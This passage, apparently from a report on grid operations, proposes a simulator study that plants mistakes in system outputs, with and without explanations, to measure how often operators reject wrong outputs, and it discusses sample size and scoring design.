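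The same simulator sessions could supply the missing measurement. If eight operators each faced 24 planted mistakes, half with explanations and half without, the company would have 96 cases per condition. That would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 15 percentage points or more in how often they reject wrong outputs, though differences between operators would add some uncertainty. The sessions would also need correct outputs, so that an operator who rejected everything would not score well. PNNL has already run experiments on how two grid visualisation tools affect decision-making, so the approach would not be new to the industry.
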